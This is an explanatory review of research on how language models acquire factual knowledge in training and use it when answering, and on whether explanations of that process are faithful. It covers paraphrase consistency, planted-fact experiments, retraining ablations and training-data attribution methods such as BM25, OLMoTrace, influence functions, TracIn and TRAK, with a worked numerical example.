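# Faithfulness of Explanations of How Language Models Acquire and Use Knowledge

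## What would a faithful explanation of a model's knowledge be?

When a large language model, a program that continues text, answers a factual question from memory, it must have acquired the fact during training, and some internal process must have turned the question into the answer. Some explanations of how a model acquires or uses knowledge list training documents, some map the model's internal workings, some cite a passage that came with the question, and some are what the model writes when a user asks how it knows. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's behaviour. Researchers contrast it with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

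### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model converts the prompt's tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through a stack of layers, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If "Paris" gets the highest probability, the model will usually add it to the text, then repeat the procedure for the next token. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes models that work this way, including GPT-4, as decoder-only.

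A model's weights are its stored numbers. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while it answers. Activations are the temporary numbers that the layers compute from a particular prompt.

Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Paris", the loss is about 0.1 when the model gave it a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01. The gradient of the loss shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on the next batch of text. Pretraining is this procedure on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning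 continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as good answers to questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

A model can also answer from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) gives one reason for doing this, which is that knowledge from training goes out of date. The model encodes the passages as activations, without changing its weights. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) treats these activations as a second kind of memory, alongside the weights, that is available for new questions without further training.

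### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. Context knowledge is information the model reads in text supplied with the question. An answer does not show which kind of knowledge it came from, and researchers use different methods to classify answers.

One way to tell whether an answer comes from a model's parameters or from the supplied text is to make the two conflict. In the framework behind *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), researchers first check how a model completes a prompt without added context. For example, it completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". They then put the false statement that Paris is the capital of Italy before the same prompt. "France" now counts as parametric knowledge, "Italy" as context knowledge, and anything else as undefined. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses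 a looser rule that counts whatever the supplied text entails as context knowledge and the rest of the output as parametric. This rule works on ordinary text without contradictions and assumes nothing about how a model stores knowledge. However, if a model is given "Paris is the capital of France" and answers "Paris", the rule counts the answer as context knowledge even if the model would have answered the same way without the passage.

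Acquiring a fact is also different from using it. A model acquires a fact in training, when gradients change its weights, and uses it afterwards, when the fixed weights process a prompt. A complete list of the documents that taught a model about Paris would not show how the model gets from "France" to "Paris" when someone asks, and tracing that process in full would not show where the fact came from. The two kinds of evidence need not agree. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports a comparison of methods that identify influential training examples with methods that identify important neurons (single units inside the network). They gave different explanations of which knowledge lay behind the same prediction.

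### What it means for a model to know a fact

The oldest common test is to have the model fill in a blank. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace this convention to Petroni and colleagues (2019), who said that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But if a model completes that sentence with "Berlin", it may still complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg", and then it is unclear whether the model knows the capital.

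A model can give a single right answer without knowing the fact. It may have only a loose association. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts "Hawaii" whenever the prompt contains "Barack Obama". To detect such associations, the study pairs each fact with a control about the same subject. For example, Albert Einstein was born in Ulm but died in Princeton, so a model that associates only one place with his name will get one of the two wrong. The model may also have memorised a string of words. In the same study, the small model RoBERTa-base had memorised 98% of the training statements, but just adding an ellipsis to the query reduced correct recall to 95%.

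Researchers therefore ask the same question in several wordings. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) built a set of 328 paraphrases for 38 relations, such as "is the capital of", and found poor consistency in every model tested. Those were early models, but later ones are inconsistent too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) put checked paraphrases to 13 models, the strongest of which, GPT-4.1, is well behind the current frontier. Average accuracy hardly changed, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when the majority verdict across wordings counted. Yet for about 30% of the questions, its answers did not all receive the same grade (correct, incorrect or not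 attempted).

Faghih and colleagues therefore report a ceiling, the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording, and a floor, the share it answers correctly in every wording. They treat the ceiling as an estimate of latent knowledge, which is somewhat generous because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. The floor can underestimate knowledge, because a model may know a fact and still answer incorrectly when the question is worded oddly.

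A model that answers a question correctly in two wordings can still fail to answer it correctly later in a conversation. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) count a fact only if a model answers both the original question and a paraphrase correctly, and then press the model to accept a false answer. They examined 46 cases in which the small model Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B had given in. With the whole conversation still in the prompt, it answered the question correctly in 16 cases. With the same weights but a neutral history in place of the conversation, it answered correctly in 42. Only the Llama model showed a clear difference; the corresponding differences for Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Dutta and colleagues measure what a model says under a stated condition, and they hold that a claim about an internal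 representation of the fact needs separate evidence.

Philosophical definitions of knowledge require more than stable answers. Fierro and colleagues adapt five of them to language models. Under one, a model knows a true statement only if it also believes everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it, which nobody can check in full. Another requires the model to have a justification. Fierro and colleagues list several candidates, including tracing the answer to training data, a chain of thought (the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer) and citations of sources, but they consider it unsettled which of these are valid. Under this definition, whether a model knows something depends partly on whether an explanation of its answer is good.

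### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. Their example is a system in which a separate component, trained on reasons written by people, generates reasons for a model's decisions. These reasons will tend to please readers, but nothing ties them to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg then imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason that the judge believes the model used. If that reason is plausible but unfaithful, they write, this may be the worst case of all.

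Their main methodological claim is that nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Ratings by human readers therefore measure plausibility. Comparison with human-written correct answers also fails, because an explanation of a wrong answer should be as faithful as an explanation of a right one, and human labels bring in ideas of how the model ought to decide.

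An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was false as a statement about the model. The argument seems sound, but it only rules out relying on human judgement of the explanation itself. People can still design a test of faithfulness and read the result.

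Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so for some inputs it will not match what the model does. A critic who searches long enough can find such an input for any method, so a yes-or-no test would reject every method. They propose asking instead for which models and tasks, or for which inputs, an explanation is faithful enough to use. For example, an account of how a model retrieves "Paris" might hold for eight wordings of the question and fail for two, and a researcher should be able to report exactly that. They left the scale for others to work out. Six years later, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

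Two models can give the same answer and still need different explanations of their knowledge. If they learned from entirely different collections of text and both answer "Paris", the correct lists of training documents differ, and a method that returned the same list for both would be wrong. An assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found beneath existing tests, but did not defend, therefore fits explanations of knowledge badly. Under this assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two models differently when their predictions match must be unfaithful.

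### Four explanations of "Paris"

A more direct approach is to ask what each explanation implies about a situation that did not occur, because a researcher can check such a counterfactual claim.

| Explanation of the answer "Paris" | Counterfactual claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A training document: an encyclopaedia article that names the capital of France | Without the article in the training data, the trained model would give "Paris" a lower probability | A model trained without the article is just as sure of "Paris" |
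| An internal pathway: components that carry information about the capital from the token "France" to the end of the prompt | Disrupting these components would change the answer, and disrupting others would matter much less | The model still answers "Paris" after the disruption |
| A supplied passage: a retrieved text saying that Paris is the capital | With a different passage, or none, the answer would change | The model answers "Paris" whether the passage names Paris, names Lyon or is missing |
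| The model's own account: "Paris is the capital because the French government sits there" | If the government sat in another city, the model would name that city | The model gives Amsterdam as the capital of the Netherlands, whose government sits in The Hague |

The encyclopaedia article is a supporting document, meaning one that states or entails the fact. It is probably not an influential document, meaning one whose removal or addition would change the model's output, because many other texts state the same common fact. Training data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to an output. Some use influence functions, formulas that estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. The standard intervention for studying the internal pathway is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation with its value from another run,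 such as one on "The capital of Italy is".

Removing a passage from the prompt can be a misleading test of whether the model used it, because the model may have another source for the answer. Suppose the model answers "Paris" both with and without the passage. It may have ignored the passage, or it may have read the answer there and relied on its weights only when the passage was missing. Substituting a passage that names Lyon is more informative, since an answer of "Lyon" would show that the model takes this kind of information from the prompt. However, the substitution creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory that the original case lacked, and the model may handle conflict differently from agreement. Removing an internal pathway can mislead in the same way if another pathway can produce the answer.

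The Netherlands test is even weaker. A model could rely on the seat of government for France and on something else for the Netherlands, so the answer "Amsterdam" makes the stated reason less credible without disproving it. Stated reasons often don't specify which cases they cover, so a researcher has to decide what they imply before testing them.

### Why the tests are indirect

It is hard to compare an explanation directly with the process it describes. Anyone can print the activations that led a model with public weights to answer "Paris", but these are unlabelled numbers, and turning them into a statement such as "the model looked up the capital" is already an interpretation that needs testing. Training is even harder to inspect, because each update combines the gradients of many documents, and the finished weights contain no record of which document changed them. Augenstein adds that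 methods for attributing a prediction to particular knowledge need a lot of computation and access to all of a model's parameters. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and Sun warns that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

One substitute is to intervene by changing the supposed cause, keeping the rest as constant as possible, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Sun lists several ways this can go wrong for explanations that highlight parts of the input. The altered input may be unlike anything the model normally meets, the change may remove useful context along with the target, and a given intervention tests only one kind of dependence. For example, deleting "France" from the prompt will surely affect the answer, but it also leaves a broken sentence, which may be responsible for the effect.

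The other substitute is to plant a known cause. Suppose researchers invent a country called Velmora, write ten documents that give its capital as Ostrel, and mix them into the training data. If the trained model can name the capital, it learned the name from those ten documents, and a tracing method that ranks unrelated texts above them has failed. Researchers can also plant a cause in the prompt by adding a hint that they have seen change the model's answers, then checking whether its stated reasons mention the hint. Planting supplies the right answer that ordinary cases lack, but only for the case that the researchers built. A method that finds the ten Velmora documents, which are all new and all about the same thing, may still fail for Paris, which appears in an enormous number of documents, most of which mention it in passing.

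## How does a model acquire a fact during training?

An explanation of how a model acquired a fact has to be faithful to the long series of weight updates that made up its training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) planted facts in the training data so that they could follow them from a known source through these updates. They had GPT-4 write passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars led by a character named Zorgon, and added these to the pretraining of OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at various points in training). Starting from a checkpoint, they trained the model as its developers had, but inserted a planted passage either once or ten times at intervals of 100 updates. After each update, they measured the probability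 the model assigned to the facts in the passage.

### Gains that fade

The probability rose within a few updates of each exposure, then fell while the model trained on other text. Chang and colleagues tested this at three depths: memorisation, where the model had to complete a sentence copied from the passage; generalisation, where it had to complete a paraphrase of that sentence; and composition, where it had to complete a sentence that combined information from several parts of the passage. The gain was largest for memorisation and smallest for composition. When every exposure used a new wording, the gap between memorisation and generalisation almost disappeared. Ten identical copies produced bigger jumps than ten rewordings at all three depths, but the model lost those gains faster, and after 2,000 updates the two conditions were about equal.

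To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that the model still had *t* updates after its last peak:

R(*t*) = (ℓ(*t*) − ℓ₀) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ is the log probability of the fact before the model first saw the passage, ℓ_peak is its highest value shortly after the last exposure, and ℓ(*t*) is its value *t* updates later. R is 1 when the model has kept the whole gain and 0 when it has lost all of it. R fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of *t*, so the model lost about as much between updates 100 and 200 as between updates 200 and 400. The gains on composition were the smallest at first, but in most conditions they shrank most slowly.

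If gains fade like this, a fact that comes up too rarely may never become probable enough for the model to state it, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still lets the model learn a fact the learnability threshold. The threshold is a hypothesis extrapolated from planted passages, and they expect it to differ between kinds of fact. It also seems to depend on the training setup, so a model might retain what it learned from a document in one training run and lose it in another. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 text sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but by their estimate that effect would disappear completely dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens of training text.

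### Learning to store facts at all

The OLMo checkpoints in this experiment had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied small models from the start of training. They trained the models on synthetic biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models' knowledge of each person with sentence templates that had never appeared with that person in training, so a model could not succeed by memorising whole sentences.

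Learning went through three phases. The models first learned overall frequencies, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible from those frequencies alone, without any information about individuals. They began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

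Zucchet and colleagues argue that during the plateau the model is building a recall circuit, a set of components that look up what it has stored. The circuit depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when processing the current one. Until attention connects the blank after "was born in" with the person's name, the training signal hardly reaches the name, and the model learns little about the person. To test this, they trained new models from scratch using attention patterns recorded from an older model. New models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Models given patterns from very early in training, when the older model attended little to names, learned more slowly than models given the patterns of an untrained model.

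This complicates the idea of a fact's source in the training data. According to Zucchet and colleagues, the final model doesn't retain data from before the end of the plateau. Yet those early biographies helped build the circuit that the model later used to learn about other people. Zucchet and colleagues also found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, unless the imbalance was too extreme. A biography of a famous person can therefore be part of the reason a model knows where an obscure person was born, even though the biography doesn't mention the obscure person.

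As soon as the models began to learn about the people in their training data, they also began to hallucinate, confidently giving wrong attributes for people who were not in the data. They were less confident about these people than about those in the data. A method that ranks training documents will still put one first for such an answer, even though none of the documents is about the person.

Later training can also remove a fact. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which earlier researchers credited with storing associations. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly helped. The models had 44 million parameters and were trained on logically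 unrelated facts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models. Still, explaining why a model does not know a fact may require identifying the text that overwrote it.

### What the number of mentions explains

Real training text is harder to study than invented biographies, because researchers first have to find out where a fact appears. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated this by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55%. Question difficulty does not seem to explain the increase, because people did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

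Counts of mentions in the training data predict average accuracy over many questions much better than they explain single facts. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled which person, place or thing each phrase in English Wikipedia refers to, including pronouns and descriptions such as "the team", and then trained models of up to a billion parameters on the text. This let them look up every training step at which two entities appeared together. How often they did so tracked accuracy better than the number of mentions of either entity alone or the number of visits to the Wikipedia pages.

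They then tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and compared which facts it had gained and lost. The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it forgot the frequent ones more often too. It forgot 5.2% of the facts whose two entities had appeared together more than a thousand times in the interval, and it learned 8% of those with one to ten such appearances. Some of these gains and losses may be due to chance, because a fact counted as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, and a small change in the weights can switch an answer between two almost equally likely candidates.

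How fast the model learned also depended on the stage of training and the type of fact. The model learned most in the last 20,000 steps, although the updates were smallest then. It learned countries fastest between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Wording may have mattered too. Among the most frequent facts, those that the model got right had more often appeared with both entities named in full, as in "Donald Trump" rather than "he". Gottesman and colleagues present this as a correlation, and suggest replacing pronouns with names in the training data to test whether it is causal.

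### Taking the documents away

Correlations cannot show that the documents gave the model the fact. Kandpal and colleagues therefore also ran a retraining test, in which researchers alter the training data, train again and compare the two models. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both entities, and trained a second model with 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents, but changed little on questions that had few, which the first model already answered badly. However, the deletions removed about 30% of the training data, and the second model trained for correspondingly fewer steps, so part of the drop may come from having less text overall. Also, only 33% of the documents in a sample they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

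Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller changes, using OLMo 2, a later version of OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their method has three stages:

1. Select facts that the model learned at a particular checkpoint. It must have answered incorrectly at every earlier checkpoint, correctly at this one, and correctly from then on until a chosen later one.
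2. In the stretch of training data just before that checkpoint, find the documents that match those facts, for example because they contain both "France" and "Paris".
3. Replace these documents with unrelated ones, almost always of exactly the same length, and repeat that stretch of training from the previous checkpoint, with all other documents in their original order.

If the model learned the facts only from the matching documents in that stretch, replacing them should lower its accuracy to that of a majority baseline, which always guesses the most common answer for the relation. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mention both entities, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the stretch, depending on the model and checkpoint. Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline. They then replaced every document that mentioned *either* entity, which suppressed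 learning completely but required changing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents.

Performance on the control items, which were all the untargeted facts, barely changed in either case, so the replacements had not simply damaged the model. In the reverse experiment, moving documents that mention both entities from the next stretch of training into the current one made the model learn many, but not all, of the facts early.

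The gap between the two kinds of replacement could have several causes. The model may have drawn on documents from before the repeated stretch of training, which Nadkarni and colleagues did not change. It may have connected two entities through a third one, across separate documents, or benefited from text about similar entities. They suggest all of these possibilities but don't test them. They also repeated only short stretches near the start of training, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, so their results give little evidence about facts that appear thousands of times over a model's full training.

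Many facts do not come as a pair of names. For three sets of multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to pick the thousand highest-scoring documents for each question. Replacing the documents found by BM25, a keyword method, cut the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 89.8% to 76.0% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The larger model's accuracy on MMLU fell much further, from 84.8% to 46.8%. Replacing documents found by a method that compares the meaning of texts had less effect in every case. All the scores remained well above the majority baselines of 25% to 28%. Raising the number to two thousand per question changed the results very little in exploratory runs.

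Nadkarni and colleagues chose these questions because the model answered them correctly in the original run. But when they repeated the same stretch of training with the original data, in the same order and from the same starting weights, average accuracy on the chosen questions was only between 78.0% and 89.8%. They attribute the differences between identical runs to noise from spreading the computation over many processors, so they averaged three to five runs for each result. If the answer to a single question changes after one retraining run, that is therefore weak evidence that the altered document mattered.

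### Facts that arrive by another route

A model can also learn a fact in one language and state it in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed material about 500 facts. The model then had to choose the right answer from five similar candidates, such as neighbouring capitals.

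| Change to the Persian training text | Share of the text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Remove sentences that name both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Remove all sentences that name the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Put neutral sentences with the subject's name in their place | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Remove random sentences that name no subject or object | 7.79% | 47.2% |

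The last row is a control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked. Removing almost 8% of the text did not lower accuracy as long as the sentences about the tested facts stayed in, so the drop to 32.4% comes from what the removed sentences were about. Removing only the sentences that name both entities left much of the knowledge in place, as in the experiments on OLMo 2. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model here pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences in the same document. In the row with neutral sentences, restoring the names without the facts made accuracy worse, which is evidence that the model did not fail simply because the names were unfamiliar.

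English text accounts for some of what remained. When trained without any Persian sentences about the subjects, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it did not. Before any Persian training, the two figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. The transfer was weak, and facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English data hardly transferred at all. The model had only 572 million parameters and the two languages share no script, so other models and language pairs may behave differently. Still, someone who searches only Persian documents for the source of a Persian answer could miss the English text the model learned it from.

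In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the training documents with placeholders such as PERSON184, then trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. Each entity kept the same placeholder throughout a document but not across documents. The models answered factual questions at close to chance level when they had no supplied text to draw on. When they were given a text, they did better than matched models trained on the original documents. On Natural Questions, for example, one model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 28.0%, against 23.8% for the matched model.

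The collapse in recall is less informative than it looks because Cohen and colleagues also put placeholders into the questions. A question about France no longer contains the word "France", so stored knowledge about France would not help. The anonymisation was also incomplete, since the software missed 10% to 13% of the names and a description can identify someone without a name. The good performance with supplied text is more useful because it shows that training on anonymised documents can still teach a model to find an answer in a passage. A model presumably learns such general skills from an ordinary document about Paris too, along with facts about Paris.

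### Many partial causes

When several documents teach the same fact, each one's contribution depends on what a researcher measures. Suppose that ten documents say that Ostrel is the capital of the invented country Velmora. Each adds 0.5 to the log probability of "Ostrel", and the model gives that answer once the total gain reaches 4. The ten documents add 5 in total, so the model still answers "Ostrel" with one document removed (a gain of 4.5) but not with three removed (a gain of 3.5). A researcher who removes one document at a time and looks only at the answer will find that no document has any influence, although the model knows the capital only because of these ten. A researcher who measures log probability will find that each document contributed a tenth of the gain.

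In actual training, however, gains fade and a document's effect depends on what the model has already learned, so the order of the documents also matters. A passing mention of the fact near the end of training may contribute much more to the final answer than a clear statement early on.

The claim that a model learned a fact from a particular encyclopaedia article can therefore be false even if the article states the fact and the model trained on it. The model may have learned the fact from other documents, or lost whatever it gained from the article. The experiments support claims about how removing a group of documents from a particular training run affects the model's knowledge of a group of facts. Retraining without a single article could in principle test a claim about that article, whether the claim came from an influence function or from the model's own account, but the researcher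 would need enough repeated runs to tell a small effect from noise.

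## How can an answer be traced to the training text behind it?

A researcher could test which documents taught a model that Paris is the capital of France by retraining the model without each candidate document in turn. That would take too much computation for a large model with hundreds of millions of training documents, so researchers rank the documents with methods that need less. Some methods search the training data for text that resembles the answer. Others use gradients to estimate how the model would change if a document were missing.

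### Searching for matching text

BM25, a standard ranking formula from search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. In the version used by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a query word that appears in *c* of the *C* documents in a collection adds this amount to the score of every document that contains it:

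ln((*C* − *c* + 0.5) / (*c* + 0.5) + 1)

Suppose a researcher searches a million documents for "The capital of Velmora is Ostrel", the invented fact from the earlier examples. If "capital" appears in 50,000 of them and "Ostrel" in ten, "capital" adds about 3.0 to a document's score and "Ostrel" adds about 11.5. Other versions of BM25 also adjust the score for the document's length and how often each word appears in it.

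Embedding search can find documents that express the same thing as the query in different words. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search returns the documents whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The network can be a separate one built for search or the language model under study. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) uses the language model itself and averages its activations over the tokens of each text to get the embedding.

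BM25 does not use the language model, so it returns the same list for every model trained on the same data, including a model that never learned the fact. Embeddings taken from the language model differ between models, but they still measure how similar two texts are, and a similar text may have had no effect in training.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for exact wording. It searches the full training data of the open OLMo models, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and it takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response. It works in five steps:

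1. Find every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer such stretch. A stretch may not run on past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The tool multiplies together the training frequencies of a stretch's tokens, so long stretches and rare words give small products, and it keeps the smallest, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
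3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, picked at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Order the documents by their BM25 scores, using the prompt and the response together as the query.

The first step is fast because the tool has an index of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the index, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary, so the tool can find them without reading through the data.

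When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found documents containing exactly the same words. Such a match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model may have learned the fact from other documents. The matching page may not support the claim either, since a page can quote a sentence in order to deny it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the response or as evidence for it. But they chose exact matching on the assumption that documents with the same wording are likely to be influential.

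The absence of a match is also weak evidence, because a model can state what it learned in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code broke the exact matches into short fragments that many files share, and that for extracts longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Matches can also fall outside the part of a response that a reader wants to trace. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions, 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. This may be partly because a decision takes few words, but the matches still give little idea of where the decision came from.

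### The influence function

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a model's predictions would change if one example had been missing from its training data (the leave-one-out question). They estimated the answer with the influence function, an older technique from statistics.

A model with weights θ has loss L(*z*, θ) on a training example *z*. We assume that training on *n* examples finds the weights θ̂ with the lowest average loss. If we give *z* a small extra weight ε, training instead minimises the average loss plus εL(*z*, θ).

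At θ̂ the gradient of the average loss is zero, because the weights are at a minimum. The extra term contributes a gradient of ε∇L(*z*, θ̂), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. The weights therefore shift until the gradient of the average loss cancels it. How far they have to shift depends on how sharply the average loss curves. The Hessian, *H*, is the table of second derivatives that records this curvature, and after a small shift Δθ the gradient of the average loss is about *H*Δθ. The two gradients cancel when

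*H*Δθ + ε∇L(*z*, θ̂) = 0, which gives Δθ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇L(*z*, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*:

Δθ ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇L(*z*, θ̂)

The last step converts this shift into a change in the loss on a query *q*, such as the question about France with the answer "Paris". For a small shift, the change is the dot product of the shift with the gradient of the query's loss, which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results:

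change in query loss ≈ (1/*n*) ∇L(*q*, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹∇L(*z*, θ̂)

If the result is positive, the model would do worse on the query without *z*. If it is negative, the model would do better.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang compare it to the resistance of the other examples to removing *z*. An example has more influence if the weights can move in its direction without raising the loss on the others much. The only document about Velmora could therefore be very influential, since changing the relevant weights would raise the loss on few other documents.

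### A worked example

The formula is easiest to check on a model with a single weight, θ. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a number *z* is ½(*z* − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 3. For the query 4, the loss is then ½(4 − 3)² = 0.5.

The gradient of the loss is θ − *z*, which is −3 for the training example 6 and −1 for the query. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so *H* = 1. Removing 6 should shift θ by ⅓ × 1 × (−3) = −1, and the query loss should change by (−1) × (−1) = 1.0. With so little data, the predicted θ is easy to compare with the mean of the two remaining numbers.

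| | With all three numbers | Predicted without 6 | Recomputed without 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Query loss | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.125 |
| Rise in query loss | | 1.0 | 2.625 |

The gap of 1.625 has two sources. First, the formula uses the Hessian of all three numbers, although removing 6 leaves only two thirds of the curvature. The mean therefore moves by 1.5 instead of the predicted 1, which accounts for 0.5 of the gap. Second, the formula treats the query loss as a straight line with the slope it has at 3. The real loss gets steeper as the mean moves away from 4, which adds ½ × 1.5² = 1.125.

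Both errors are tiny when each example is a small part of the data. With a thousand copies of each number, the formula predicts that removing a single 6 will raise the query loss by 0.001000, and recomputing the mean gives 0.001001. These two errors would hardly matter for one document among hundreds of millions if training had reached a single best set of weights and someone could compute the Hessian.

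### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 64 billion billion entries, which makes the matrix far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang approximated the product of *H*⁻¹ and the query's gradient without writing out the Hessian, using many small steps that each take about as much computation as a gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, an accurate result often takes thousands of these steps. The method also needs the gradient of every training document, which for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much computation as pretraining did.

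TracIn follows the course of training instead of using the Hessian. Akyürek and colleagues describe it as estimating how much each training step on a document changed the loss on the query. To a first approximation, a step lowers the loss by the step size times the dot product of the document's gradient and the query's gradient. TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training.

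Timing greatly affects the score even in the example with three numbers. With a step size of 0.1, a step on the number 6 scores 0.1 × (−6) × (−4) = 2.4 when θ is still 0, but only 0.1 × (−3) × (−1) = 0.3 when θ has reached 3. A method that uses only the final weights can miss a document that had its effect early in training. Akyürek and colleagues describe a related problem they call saturation, in which further training on a fact the model has already learned leaves almost no signal for a gradient method to detect. TracIn can also overstate a document's influence, because it counts every immediate gain in full even if the gain later fades, as it did for the planted facts.

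*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a simpler model. Near its final weights, a network's output changes almost in proportion to small changes in the weights, so the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients. Statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two answers. That formula also corrects for the lost curvature that caused the first error above, and TRAK adapts it to networks. To save memory, TRAK shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a table of random numbers (random projection), which roughly preserves the dot products. It also combines results from a few separately trained models.

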